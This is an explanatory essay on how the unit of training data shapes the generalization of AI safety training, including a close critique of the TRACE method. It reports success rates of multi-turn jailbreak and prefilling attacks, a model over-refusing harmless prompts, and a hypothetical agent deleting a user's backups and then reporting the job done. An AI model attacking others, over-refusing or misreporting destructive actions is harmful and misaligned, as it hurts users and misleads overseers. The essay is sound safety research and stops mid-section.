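# How the unit of training data shapes which safety behaviors generalize

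## How conversations and agent runs are cut into training examples

A large language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of documents. They then post-train it to shape how it answers people, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes, and which requests it declines. Most of what developers call safety training happens during post-training.

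Developers preparing post-training data have to decide how much of an interaction to put in each example. This amount is usually called the unit of training data. An example can hold a single user message and the model's reply, or a whole conversation. For an agent, a model that works on a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, an example can hold a full run with a hundred tool calls. The choice matters for safety because a deployed model receives harmful requests in all of these forms, but its developers may have trained it to refuse in only one. Researchers disagree about how well refusals learned in one form generalize to the others, partly because they use "unit" to mean several different things.

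### The vocabulary and the main training methods

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the model under training, which assigns probabilities to its next output given the input so far. A *turn* is one user message together with the model's reply. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one conversation or agent run. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, represents it as $(q_1, r_1, \dots, q_T, r_T)$, with $q$ for inputs and $r$ for replies. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which reinforcement learning adds up reward. It can be shorter than the trajectory, as when a trainer treats every reply in a long conversation as a separate episode.

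Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect example replies and train the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that trainers normally *mask* the prompt. The prompt stays in the context, but its tokens don't count toward the loss (the quantity that training reduces), so the model learns to write answers rather than to predict users' questions.

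Picking the better of two replies is often easier than writing a good one. Preference tuning uses such choices, made by people or other models, to train the policy to favor the better reply. Some methods train the policy on the choices directly, while others first train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a human rater. The standard reward model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula doesn't fix the length of $y$, which could be one sentence or an entire conversation.

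In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own outputs, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Lambert reduces the whole family of algorithms to one shape:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in the model's parameters $\theta$ that makes output $y_t$ more likely in context $c_t$. The number $\Psi_t$ measures how good that output was. The update makes the output more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

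The early recipe trained models on single replies, and in this standard setup one prompt and one completion make a complete episode. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and then training on human rankings of outputs. Lambert says the recipe used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

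### Four choices inside one phrase

"Unit of training data" combines four separate choices that developers make. The *context* is the text the model receives before it produces an output. The *trained tokens* are those whose probability the update raises or lowers. The *scored span* is the part of the trajectory that a reward model or judge grades. The *credit horizon* is how far back a reward reinforces or discourages earlier outputs.

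All four are about the same size in single-reply training, but in agent training their sizes can vary separately. In the setup of *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), automatic tests inspect the state of the environment after the run ends and return a 1 or a 0. They don't check the commands the agent wrote along the way, which may run to thousands of tokens.

In *Agent Lightning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate the size of a training example from the credit horizon. Earlier systems, they write, often joined all the turns of a run into one long sequence and masked whatever the model had not generated. Their framework cuts the run into one example per model call, each with its own input, output and reward. The input can be a summary of earlier steps instead of the full record. Every call receives the same value, the final return of the whole episode, so credit still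 spans the entire run even though the examples are separate.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a third arrangement. The method picks a random turn in a conversation, has the current policy write two different replies there, and continues each version to the end. A reward model scores both finished conversations. The method then uses the difference between the scores to train the policy on only those two replies, even though the scores cover whole conversations.

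A developer who reports having "trained on multi-turn data" has therefore told readers very little about how the conversations were used. The model could have learned only from the last reply in each conversation, or from every reply, with a single judgment applied to the whole conversation.

### Last replies and unrolled conversations

The most common way to fit a conversation into a single-reply pipeline is to treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt. For a conversation $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_H, y_H$, with user messages $x$ and replies $y$, the trainer puts everything up to and including $x_H$ into the context and optimizes only $y_H$. Gao and colleagues describe this as the usual way to handle datasets such as Anthropic HH, a public collection of multi-turn dialogues. "Direct Preference Optimization", which introduced the popular preference-tuning method of that name, handled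 the dataset this way. According to Lambert, raters also normally state a preference only on the final prompt when the data is collected.

The convention is easy to adopt because existing software runs unchanged. However, the policy learns nothing from the earlier replies about how to write such replies, because they serve only as context. Another model may have written them, so in use the policy can face histories unlike those in its training set (a mismatch known as covariate shift).

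The alternative is to *unroll* the conversation, so that a conversation of four turns becomes four examples. The first trains the model to produce reply 1 from message 1 alone, the second trains it to produce reply 2 from the first turn and message 2, and so on. A trainer can also keep the conversation whole, mask only the user's messages, and train on all four replies in a single pass.

For supervised fine-tuning these last two options come to nearly the same thing. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the total loss is

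$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n)$$

whether the terms sit in $N$ files or in one. What differences remain are in the bookkeeping. If the trainer averages the loss within each example, a token in a four-token reply carries a weight of 1/4 and a token in a seven-token reply only 1/7. Long conversations supply more examples than short ones, and Lambert warns that careless unrolling can bias the data. There is also the matter of hidden reasoning. Many systems erase the model's reasoning from earlier turns to save cost, so a single pass over the full record can train a reply on context that it would never have in use.

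For supervised fine-tuning at least, some arguments about "single replies" versus "full conversations" are therefore about file format. Training on only the last reply is a real restriction, but cutting a conversation into pieces and training on every piece restricts little, as long as each piece keeps its context. Splitting matters more when training uses scores, because an unrolled example for reply 2 leaves out everything that reply led to.

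### One decision or a sequence of them

Theorists describe single-reply training as a *contextual bandit*. The policy receives a context from a dataset, takes one action, and gets a reward. Its action does not affect which context comes next.

In a *Markov decision process*, the next state depends on the current state and the policy's action. In the version Gao and colleagues use for dialogue, the state at turn $h$ is the transcript so far, the action is the reply $y_h$, and the user's next message is drawn from a distribution that depends on both. A reply's value is the expected reward from giving it and continuing to the end of the conversation. A clarifying question may score badly as an answer, because it answers nothing, but still lead to the best conversation available.

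Li and colleagues distinguish static settings, where the transcript exists in advance, from interactive ones, where the model's reply changes what it observes next. They classify MT-Bench, a well-known test of 80 two-turn dialogues, as largely static. Last-reply training is also static in this sense, and even a fifty-turn context does not make it sequential.

The label "Markov decision process" can also mislead, because it fits a single reply too, where each token is an action and the text so far is the state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning distributes credit, distinguishes single replies from agent runs. The next state in a reply is just the old text plus one token, whereas in an agent run the environment responds, often unpredictably, and the model observes only part of the environment's state.

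In reinforcement learning, the discount factor $\gamma$ sets the credit horizon. A reward that arrives $k$ steps after an output counts toward that output with weight $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 1$ a late reward counts in full, and at $\gamma = 0$, a setting often called myopic, only the immediate reward counts. Lambert writes that training on human feedback almost always uses $\gamma = 1$ because the score covers the completion as a whole. This choice has no effect across turns when the episode is a single reply, but when the episode is a conversation or an agent run, it gives each output full credit for rewards that arrive in later turns.

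### A conversation that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0

Suppose a judge scores each reply in a four-turn conversation, giving a 1 if it is acceptable and a 0 if it breaks a safety rule, and the replies score 1, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose also that comparable replies average 0.5, and that half of comparable conversations contain no violation.

The averages matter because trainers usually subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected score, from each reply's score before they update the policy. A reply that scores 0 would have no effect on the update without a baseline, but with a baseline of 0.5 it gets a weight of −0.5 and becomes less likely. The table gives the resulting weight $\Psi_t$ for each reply.

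| Training scheme | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | untrained | untrained | untrained | −0.5 |
| Each reply on its own score | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| One score for the conversation: the sum | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| One score for the conversation: pass or fail | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each reply on its own and all later scores | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

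Last-reply training discourages the violation, but the model learns nothing from the three good replies before it. Per-turn training reinforces the first three replies and discourages the fourth, which is what most people would want here.

The two rows with a single score have opposite results. If the judge adds up the four scores, the conversation scores 3, above the expected 2, and training reinforces every reply, including the one that broke the rule. If the judge instead fails any conversation that contains a violation, training discourages all four replies, even though three were fine. Both developers could truthfully say that they score whole conversations. For safety, how the judge combines the scores for each reply may matter as much as the length of the scored span.

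In the last row, each reply's weight depends on its own score and the scores of all later replies. These scores add up to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four replies, the expected sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and each weight is the actual sum minus the expected sum. Reply 3 was acceptable, but its weight is zero because the failure in reply 4 cancels its credit. The scores alone can't establish whether that is fair. Reply 3 may have led to the violation, for instance by agreeing to a premise that reply 4 then acted on, or it may have had nothing to do with it.

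Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use scores, so with the last-reply convention it would train the model to imitate the violation. Developers filter their data to prevent this, but dropping the whole conversation also discards three usable replies that unrolling would have kept.

A single score per trajectory can still be right on average. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, prove that when the choice at a step has no effect on the outcome, the misplaced credit at that step cancels out over many samples, though it adds noise. They compare training on one score per trajectory with training on a separate, accurate estimate for each step. The separate estimates have an advantage in signal-to-noise ratio that grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of steps that affect the outcome. If $\rho$ drops from 1/4 to 1/100, the advantage grows fivefold. In an artificial environment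 where they could set $\rho$ exactly, the formula accounted for 99.9% of the variation. The result assumes near-perfect estimates for each step, which take a lot of compute to get for large models, and a single score remains competitive where most steps matter.

### Adding a tool call

Now suppose the fourth user message asks the model to free up disk space. The model reasons privately, issues a command that lists the files, and receives the list. It reasons again, issues a command that deletes a large folder, receives a confirmation, and tells the user that the job is done. The fourth turn, previously just a message and a reply, now has two cycles of reasoning, command and result between them. Papers on agents often call each such cycle a turn, although it contains no user message. Calling it a "step" avoids using "turn" for two different things.

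*PACT* (2026) writes an agent trajectory as $(u_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, u_T, a_T, o_T, y)$, where $u_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ is the tool call, $o_t$ is the tool result, and $y$ is the final answer. The model generates everything except the tool results, which serve only as context for later decisions. Trainers therefore mask the results from the loss, as they do with user messages, so that the model does not learn to predict them.

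The scored span is harder to decide. A judge could read only the closing message, which sounds fine, or an automatic test could check how much space is free. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for programming tasks, where the score can depend on whether the final patch passes the relevant tests. Either method would probably give this run a 1, but a judge who read the full run could notice that the deleted folder held the user's only backups.

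In the common setup that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, the trainer then assigns credit by turning one binary reward into a single number and applying it to every token the model generated, including reasoning and tool calls. If the disk-space test passes and the run beats its baseline, the update reinforces the deletion along with everything else the model generated in that run. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes rewards for individual steps, notes that a final reward can rank a successful run above failed ones but cannot separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same run.

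Longer examples make this worse. Zhang estimates that a single answer in the early recipe was about 500 tokens long. Agent runs commonly take 10 to 100 steps or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and runs in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens. When such a run fails, a wrong call at the third step gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it.

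### Where people disagree

Researchers disagree about which of these settings a developer has to get right for safe behavior to hold in situations that training did not cover. Some think single responses can be enough, because a model that has learned what a harmful request is should recognize one anywhere. Others want whole conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues that single-turn preferences compare only "local" decisions within a shared conversation and miss how those decisions compare with other paths the conversation could have taken. A third group holds that agents need training on full runs with tool calls, since refusing in words and refraining from an action may be different skills. A fourth view is that content matters more than format, and that varied examples with good reasons in them will generalize at any length. A fifth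 view, which concerns only the credit horizon, is that earlier steps should not be rewarded for later outcomes, because a model rewarded for distant outcomes has an incentive to steer toward them in ways its overseers would not approve of.

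## The view that training on single responses can be enough

Much refusal training already uses single replies, and there is a reasonable case for leaving it that way. One reason is that single replies take less work to rate, because the rater doesn't have to track how each turn of a conversation changes the meaning of the next. *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a related task, labeling how a user's preferences shift over a dialogue. In that task, annotators worked more efficiently with a one-turn format.

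Credit is also easier to assign with single responses. If a reply is harmful, the trainer knows which output to discourage, whereas the conversation that scored 1, 1, 1 and 0 in the previous section supported five different updates. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that trainers can recast multi-turn reinforcement learning as repeated single-turn training. Here, a reply counts as better if the conversation would go on to earn more reward under the old policy. If a new policy gives a better reply than the old one in every situation, it also does better over whole conversations. This only partly supports the view, because the method trains on single replies but learns which ones are better from complete conversations.

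Longer examples can also make a model worse. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two separate sets of about 700 examples, one entirely single-turn and the other entirely multi-turn. The original model scored 22.7 on a test of multi-turn tool use, compared with 20.2 after single-turn training and 15.9 after multi-turn training. They suggest that multi-turn data is noisier because errors accumulate over a long example. But neither set helped on this test, each result comes from one training run, and the test measured skill rather than safety. Other evidence on skill favors multi-turn training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that it lets agents solve tasks that the base model cannot solve even with repeated attempts,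 a gain that earlier work had not found for single-turn training.

For safety, the argument that matters most is about where attacks end up. An attacker can approach a harmful goal through a great many conversations, but the harmful answers at the end tend to look alike. A developer who makes those answers very unlikely after a direct request may therefore have made them unlikely everywhere. (There are even cases in which chat data improved the behavior of agents.)

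Early results were discouraging. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced W-DOOR, which uses single requests to train a model to refuse even after a harmful reply has begun, and gives extra weight to words such as "cannot" that turn a reply into a refusal. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply succeeded 54.7% of the time before this training and 3.4% after it. The success rate of multi-turn attacks fell only from 52.1% to 44.7%. The researchers suspected that the cause was a lack of multi-turn or long-context training data.

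The fullest defense of the view is *TRACE* (Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure), published in October 2026 by Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues. It keeps the single-turn data and changes the training objective. Two other methods are also called TRACE. One is the step-reward method for agents in the previous section. The other, from August 2026, trains on whole dialogues and treats a single prompt as a dialogue of length one. From here on, *TRACE* refers to the October method.

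### What a low training loss leaves open

*TRACE* begins with a proposition that seems to argue against training on single responses. It states that training loss on single replies, no matter how low, does not by itself put a useful limit on risk over a conversation. The proof constructs two models that behave identically on every training prompt and so have the same loss. The attack opens with a message longer than any training prompt, so every history it produces falls outside the training set. On those histories, one model always answers safely and the other never does, so over $T$ turns they give 0 and $T$ unsafe replies, respectively.

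No real pair of models behaves like this, and the proof doesn't establish how likely such a failure is. It also gives no reason to prefer longer training examples. Any finite training set leaves out some histories, so the same construction works against a set of whole conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that it applies to their own objective. The proof does show that we can't infer safety from the loss without a further assumption about how the model generalizes.

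The proposition also shows a weakness in preference tuning. A trainer can make a rejected reply far less likely just by making its first word unlikely. Each later word may remain as probable as before, given the words that precede it. If so, once an attacker gets past the opening, the tuning does nothing to stop the model from completing the reply.

There is also the matter of repetition. Suppose that a model which has not yet failed has at least probability $p$ of failing on each turn. It gets through $T$ turns safely with probability at most $(1-p)^T$, so the probability of at least one failure is at least

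$$1 - (1 - p)^T$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $T = 10$, the attack succeeds at least 40% of the time, so a failure rate that looks tolerable in a single-turn test is poor for a ten-turn conversation.

The formula also gives a reason to keep working on single replies. If better training cuts $p$ to 0.005, the ten-turn risk falls to about 5%, but the 70-turn risk is still about 30%. Both figures assume that $p$ stays the same on every turn.

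The failure rate probably doesn't stay constant over a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open-weight models converse with a persistent adversarial user, played by a second copy of the same model. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. The study used only two harmful prompts. It also kept counting replies after a model's first unsafe one, so these figures don't exactly match the formula's $p$, which covers only conversations that have stayed safe so far. Even so, the trend suggests that using a first-turn failure rate in the formula will give too low an answer.

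### When suppression carries over

The central theorem of *TRACE* gives conditions under which training on single replies does limit risk over a conversation. It works token by token. At any point in a reply, some of the possible next tokens would carry it into harmful content, and the model gives those tokens some total probability, called the unsafe mass. The theorem pairs dangerous points in a conversation with points in the training examples where the request has the same harmful intent. It then states that

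$$R_T \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L$$

where $R_T$ is the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ turns.

The risk budget $B$ is the original model's total unsafe mass over all the dangerous points that the attack reaches. Coverage $\rho$ is the share of this budget at points that have a training partner where suppression worked. Suppression $\Delta$ measures the reduction at those partners, where training cut the unsafe mass to at most $e^{-\Delta}$ of its original value. Transfer slack $\varepsilon$ allows the unsafe masses at a point in a conversation and at its training partner to differ by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. The slack counts twice, once for the original model and once for the trained one. Leakage $L$ is any increase in unsafe mass at points that training did not cover.

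If $\rho = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\Delta = 2$ and $L = 0$, training has cut the unsafe mass at the training examples to about 14% of its old value. After allowing for slack, the fraction at covered points in the conversation is $e^{0.4 - 2} \approx 0.20$. The bound is then $[1 - 0.8 \times (1 - 0.20)]B$, or about $0.36B$.

If $\varepsilon$ rises to 1 and everything else stays the same, the exponent becomes $2 - 2 = 0$, the bracket becomes 1, and the bound is $B$. The theorem then guarantees no reduction, even though training was as successful on its own examples as before. More suppression could compensate for the larger $\varepsilon$, since the condition is $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$. However, coverage limits how low the bound can go. With $\rho = 0.8$, even perfect suppression leaves a bound of $0.2B$.

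$B$ uses the original model's probabilities on the conversations that the attack has with the *new* model, which may be quite different from those it would have with the original, so $0.36B$ does not represent a 64% fall from the original model's risk. For example, the original model might give one unsafe reply on average when attacked. If the new model refuses early, an adaptive attacker might try other approaches and reach histories on which the original model would have been much weaker, so that $B$ is 3. The bound would then allow about 1.08 unsafe replies on average, more than the original model gave.

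The budget also sums probabilities over tokens rather than replies, so it can exceed the number of turns. The bound limits the probability that an attack succeeds only if its right-hand side is below 1. The theorem provides a useful list of the things that have to go right, but it is not a certificate for any particular model.

### How the method trains on single replies

Each training example in *TRACE* has a harmful request, a safe reply to imitate and a harmful reply to suppress. The median safe reply is only 14 words long, so it matters a lot which words the training emphasizes.

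To choose the weights, the method compares two frozen models: the original, and a copy of it with the refusal behavior removed. For each token $j$ of the safe reply it computes

$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j)$$

where both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens. The score is high where the original model finds a token much more likely than its altered copy does, which suggests that the token belongs to the act of refusing. Working backward from the end of the reply, the method then adds to each token a discounted share of what follows:

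$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

Suppose the reply is "I cannot help", with token scores of 0.6, 1 and 0, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The totals are 1.1, 1 and 0. A scheme like W-DOOR's would give "cannot" the most weight because it has the highest score, but here "I" has the highest total because it leads into "cannot". The method compares each total with the median for the reply, caps extreme values and converts the result into a weight. After some smaller adjustments, it makes the weights average 1 and trains the policy to reproduce the reply, with heavier tokens counting for more.

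Despite the word "trajectory" in the name, this credit moves only between the tokens of one reply, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it fades within a few tokens. Extending its reach by raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the mean success rate of multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 27.14% to 40.26%. With $\lambda = 0$, the rate was 43.55%.

To suppress the harmful reply, the method first finds up to ten positions where the harmful token's probability under the current policy is highest relative to the original model. Penalizing that token alone might just move the probability to a synonym, so the method also takes the policy's ten most likely tokens at each position. It builds a target distribution that puts half its weight on the harmful token and spreads the other half over all ten in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Training then pushes the policy away from this target.

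The step doesn't always make the alternatives less likely, as intended. An appendix shows that its direct effect is to lower an alternative's logit, the raw score behind its probability, if the listed tokens together hold less than half of the probability, and to raise it if they hold more, as a model's ten most likely tokens often do. Some of the alternatives may also be safe words. The researchers acknowledge this, and in the theorem that links their method to the risk bound, they assume that the unsafe alternatives became less likely.

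The remaining component is a penalty on the size of the gradient, which discourages large changes to the model so that it keeps its general abilities. The penalty replaces the harmless examples that trainers usually mix in for this purpose. Without it, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was even lower, at 20.89%, but scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense fell 2.39 and 3.76 points below the original model's.

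### What the experiments found

The researchers trained five open-weight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 400 single-turn examples and no conversations. They then tested the models against seven multi-turn attacks. Two replay fixed user messages, and in the other five a separate model writes each message in response to the target model's replies. An attack counts as successful if a judge marks any of the target's replies as harmful.

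*TRACE* had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 model-attack pairs, with a mean of 28.98%. The paper gives 52.81% for "previous methods", which is W-DOOR's mean over the same pairs. Choosing the best earlier method for each model gives 51.88%. The original models, before this training, average about 57.1%, so W-DOOR improved on them by only about four points. The table gives the mean success rate over the seven attacks.

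| Model | Original | W-DOOR | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 59.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.9% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 59.0% | 34.4% |

Some of these numbers look wrong. The paper's seven results for the original Qwen-3.5-27B match those for the original Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places. W-DOOR's results on Qwen-3.6-27B match its results on Llama in six of seven cases. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence. W-DOOR also ran on both 27-billion-parameter models without its token weights or its harmless examples, which makes it a weaker baseline. The main result still holds if we drop those two models. On the three smaller ones, the means are 27.0% and 54.1%.

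Other features of the design probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers chose its settings on Llama using the same benchmarks they report, although similar settings then worked on the other models. The comparison leaves out an earlier method that alters a model's internal representations. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, multi-turn attacks had succeeded 21.3% of the time against that method and 44.7% against W-DOOR. The automatic judge also makes mistakes, and in one published transcript it marks a refusal as a successful attack. However, one of the seven attacks used a different judge, and on that attack the method beat the best alternative by 22 to 39 points on every model.

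A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. On Llama, the default version of the method refused 17.23% of safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, compared with 5.48% for the original model. In one example, the model listed common criticisms of political leaders but then refused to discuss which ones people direct at the current president, because this might be illegal or harmful. But over-refusal can't account for most of the gain. With a weaker gradient setting, the method refused 12.15% of safe prompts, close to W-DOOR's 11.75%, yet attacks succeeded 31.32% of the time on average, compared with 59.28% for W-DOOR. The safe prompts were all single messages, so we don't know how often the model refuses harmless requests late in a long conversation.

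The strongest evidence that single responses can be enough may be how badly the other objectives did with the same 400 examples. All seven left Qwen-3.6-27B easier to attack than before. On Llama, removing the token weights from *TRACE* raised attack success from 27.14% to 50.37%. A different use of the same short examples removed about half of the failures, so short training examples can't be the whole reason that earlier safety training failed in conversation.

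### Shared intent and the failures that remain

A 29% attack success rate is still a serious problem, and some cases are worse than that average. The longest attack, at about 70 turns, succeeded 54% of the time on average and 77% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B. Two single-turn attacks never succeeded more than 3.27% of the time on any of the trained models. Adaptation explains some of that gap, because the single-turn attacks used fixed prompts written in advance. But the two multi-turn attacks that replay fixed messages still succeeded about 17% of the time, compared with 34% for the five adaptive ones.

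The explanation may lie in the theorem's requirement that $\varepsilon$ be small, meaning that a harmful intent carries roughly the same risk whether the user states it in one message or develops it over ten. *TRACE* cites some support for this from Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that varying a single-turn attack recovers much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks. If so, the conversation itself adds less risk than it seems to.

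Other evidence points to a larger $\varepsilon$. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) attributes many failures to how the context evolves, and finds that giving the model a role to play can shift its behavior abruptly. Salmani and Lewis observed that the assistant's replies kept getting less safe even as a classifier rated more of the adversarial user's messages as safe. As they point out, a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful goal, so this doesn't isolate the effect of history. Still, we would expect this pattern if a model's earlier concessions make the next one easier, and a training set of isolated requests contains no earlier concessions.

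The researchers could have tested the assumption directly by pairing points in attack conversations with training examples of the same intent, measuring the unsafe mass at both, and seeing how far the two differ. They report no estimates of coverage or slack. If they accepted only partners with exactly the same partial reply, $\varepsilon$ would reflect the dialogue alone, but few points would have a partner and $\rho$ would be small. Looser matching would raise $\rho$ but add the extra mismatch to $\varepsilon$. The low attack rates show that something carried over from single replies to conversations, but not that it was shared intent, because a general increase in the tendency to refuse would produce some of the same results.

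The experiments also lack the most informative comparison, which is between training on single responses and training on whole conversations. None of the seven earlier methods was trained on conversations. X-Boundary has its own multi-turn training set, but the researchers gave it the same 400 single-turn examples as every other method. This makes the comparison between objectives fair, but leaves open whether the same effort spent on whole conversations would have worked better. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) is motivated by the suspicion that safety learned from single turns fails as context accumulates.

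## The view that training should use whole conversations

A model's reply to a user becomes part of the input for its next reply. By the fifth turn, the model is responding to text it partly wrote itself, and its training data may contain nothing similar. This is the main reason some researchers want to train on whole conversations, and it applies even to models that handle single requests well.

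### Histories that another model wrote

Last-reply training includes the earlier turns as context, but another model has usually written them. Gao and colleagues argue that the resulting covariate shift, a mismatch between the histories a model is trained on and those it helps create in use, explains several known weaknesses of chat models, such as their failure to ask for missing information. A model with low error on the dataset's conversations can still behave badly when the earlier replies are its own. Programs that learn to drive by copying an expert have the same problem. The expert stays in the middle of the lane, so the program never practices recovering after it drifts.

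Suppose the training conversations come from a careful model that refuses at the first sign of trouble. The model trained on them is slightly less careful, and at the third turn it gives a partial answer that the careful model would have withheld. The user's fourth message builds on that answer. No training conversation shows how to pull back from this position, because the careful model never got into it.

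Small differences add up over a conversation, just as a small risk of failure on each turn does. If each of the policy's replies has a 5% chance of taking the conversation outside what the training histories cover, and the conversation never returns, then 37% of conversations are already outside it when the policy starts its tenth reply.

Longer examples don't solve this on their own. A fixed set of ten-turn conversations has the same weakness as a fixed set of long prompts if another model wrote the replies. The usual remedy is on-policy data, where the current policy takes part in the conversations and then trains on its own replies. So the argument supports both letting the policy write its own histories and training its early replies for their effect on later turns.

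### Two methods from 2024

REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues that writes two replies at a random turn and plays out both conversations, makes both changes. Let $y$ and $y'$ be the two replies at the same point $s$, and let $r$ and $r'$ be the scores of the finished conversations. Training minimizes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

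where $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\pi$ is the new one, and $\eta$ controls how far the policy can move. The expression is zero when the odds of $y$ over $y'$ have grown by a factor of $e^{\eta(r - r')}$. With $\eta = 1$ and scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the factor is about 1.8, so two replies that were equally likely end up at about 65 to 35 relative to each other. A single continuation is a noisy measure of a reply, since the user could have responded differently. The difference is still right on average, because both continuations start from the same point and use the same policy.

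The experiments separate the effects of the two changes. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 test prompts. The first three rows below use REBEL, the single-turn algorithm that REFUEL extends.

| Who wrote the history | Which replies training changes | Average win rate | Win rate at turn 5 |
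|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Last only | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| The dataset | Any turn | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| The current policy | Last only | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| The current policy | Any turn (REFUEL) | 56.6% | 58.6% |

Each change adds nearly three points on average, and together they add about five. Sampling error on 500 prompts is around two points at any one turn, so a gap at a single turn is weak evidence, but each change also helped when the researchers applied it to two other algorithms. REFUEL did worse at the first turn, where no history exists, winning 55.2% of comparisons while last-reply training on the dataset's histories won 60.0%.

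A second experiment suggests that making only one of the changes can make results worse. In this experiment, the user's messages came from a dataset and stayed the same whatever the model replied. On one dataset, last-reply training won 70.4% of comparisons and REFUEL won 79.6%, but training on any turn with the dataset's histories won only 34.4%. On the other dataset, Anthropic HH, the methods differed little, all winning between 78.6% and 82.8%.

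REFUEL still needs a numerical score for each conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, from the same year, introduces Multi-turn Preference Optimization, which needs only a judge who can pick the better of two finished conversations. The policy holds two conversations from the same starting prompt, and training favors replies that tend to lead to the preferred one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The algorithm aims for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time in such comparisons. The paper proves that an idealized version of the algorithm, which stores separate probabilities for every situation, reaches this equilibrium.

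Whole-conversation preferences can capture delayed effects that a rater can't see at a single turn. The paper's example is a seller who opens with a very high price, which looks like a mistake but may be the start of a good negotiation. Whole-conversation preferences also let the judge compare approaches that differ from the first reply onward. In safety, an early question about what the user is working on might help only three turns later, when the user makes a riskier request and their earlier answer makes its purpose clear.

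In the main test of this method, a teacher model explained topics to a simulated student. For a model of 3 billion parameters, the judge preferred the better variant of Multi-turn Preference Optimization to single-turn training in 95% of pairs. Some of this advantage came from the algorithm. When both sides used ordinary reward-model training and differed only in whether the feedback covered a turn or a conversation, the judge preferred conversation-level feedback in 82% of pairs, and in 55% for a smaller model. One single-turn baseline let its judge see how the conversation continued after each candidate reply, but it still lost 63% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to such feedback describing the policy as it was when they collected the data, and going out of date as training changes the policy.

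The same model supplied the training preferences and judged the main test, so these results show how well the policy learned that model's preferences. Neither paper's experiments measure resistance to harmful requests.

### Adapting the idea to safety

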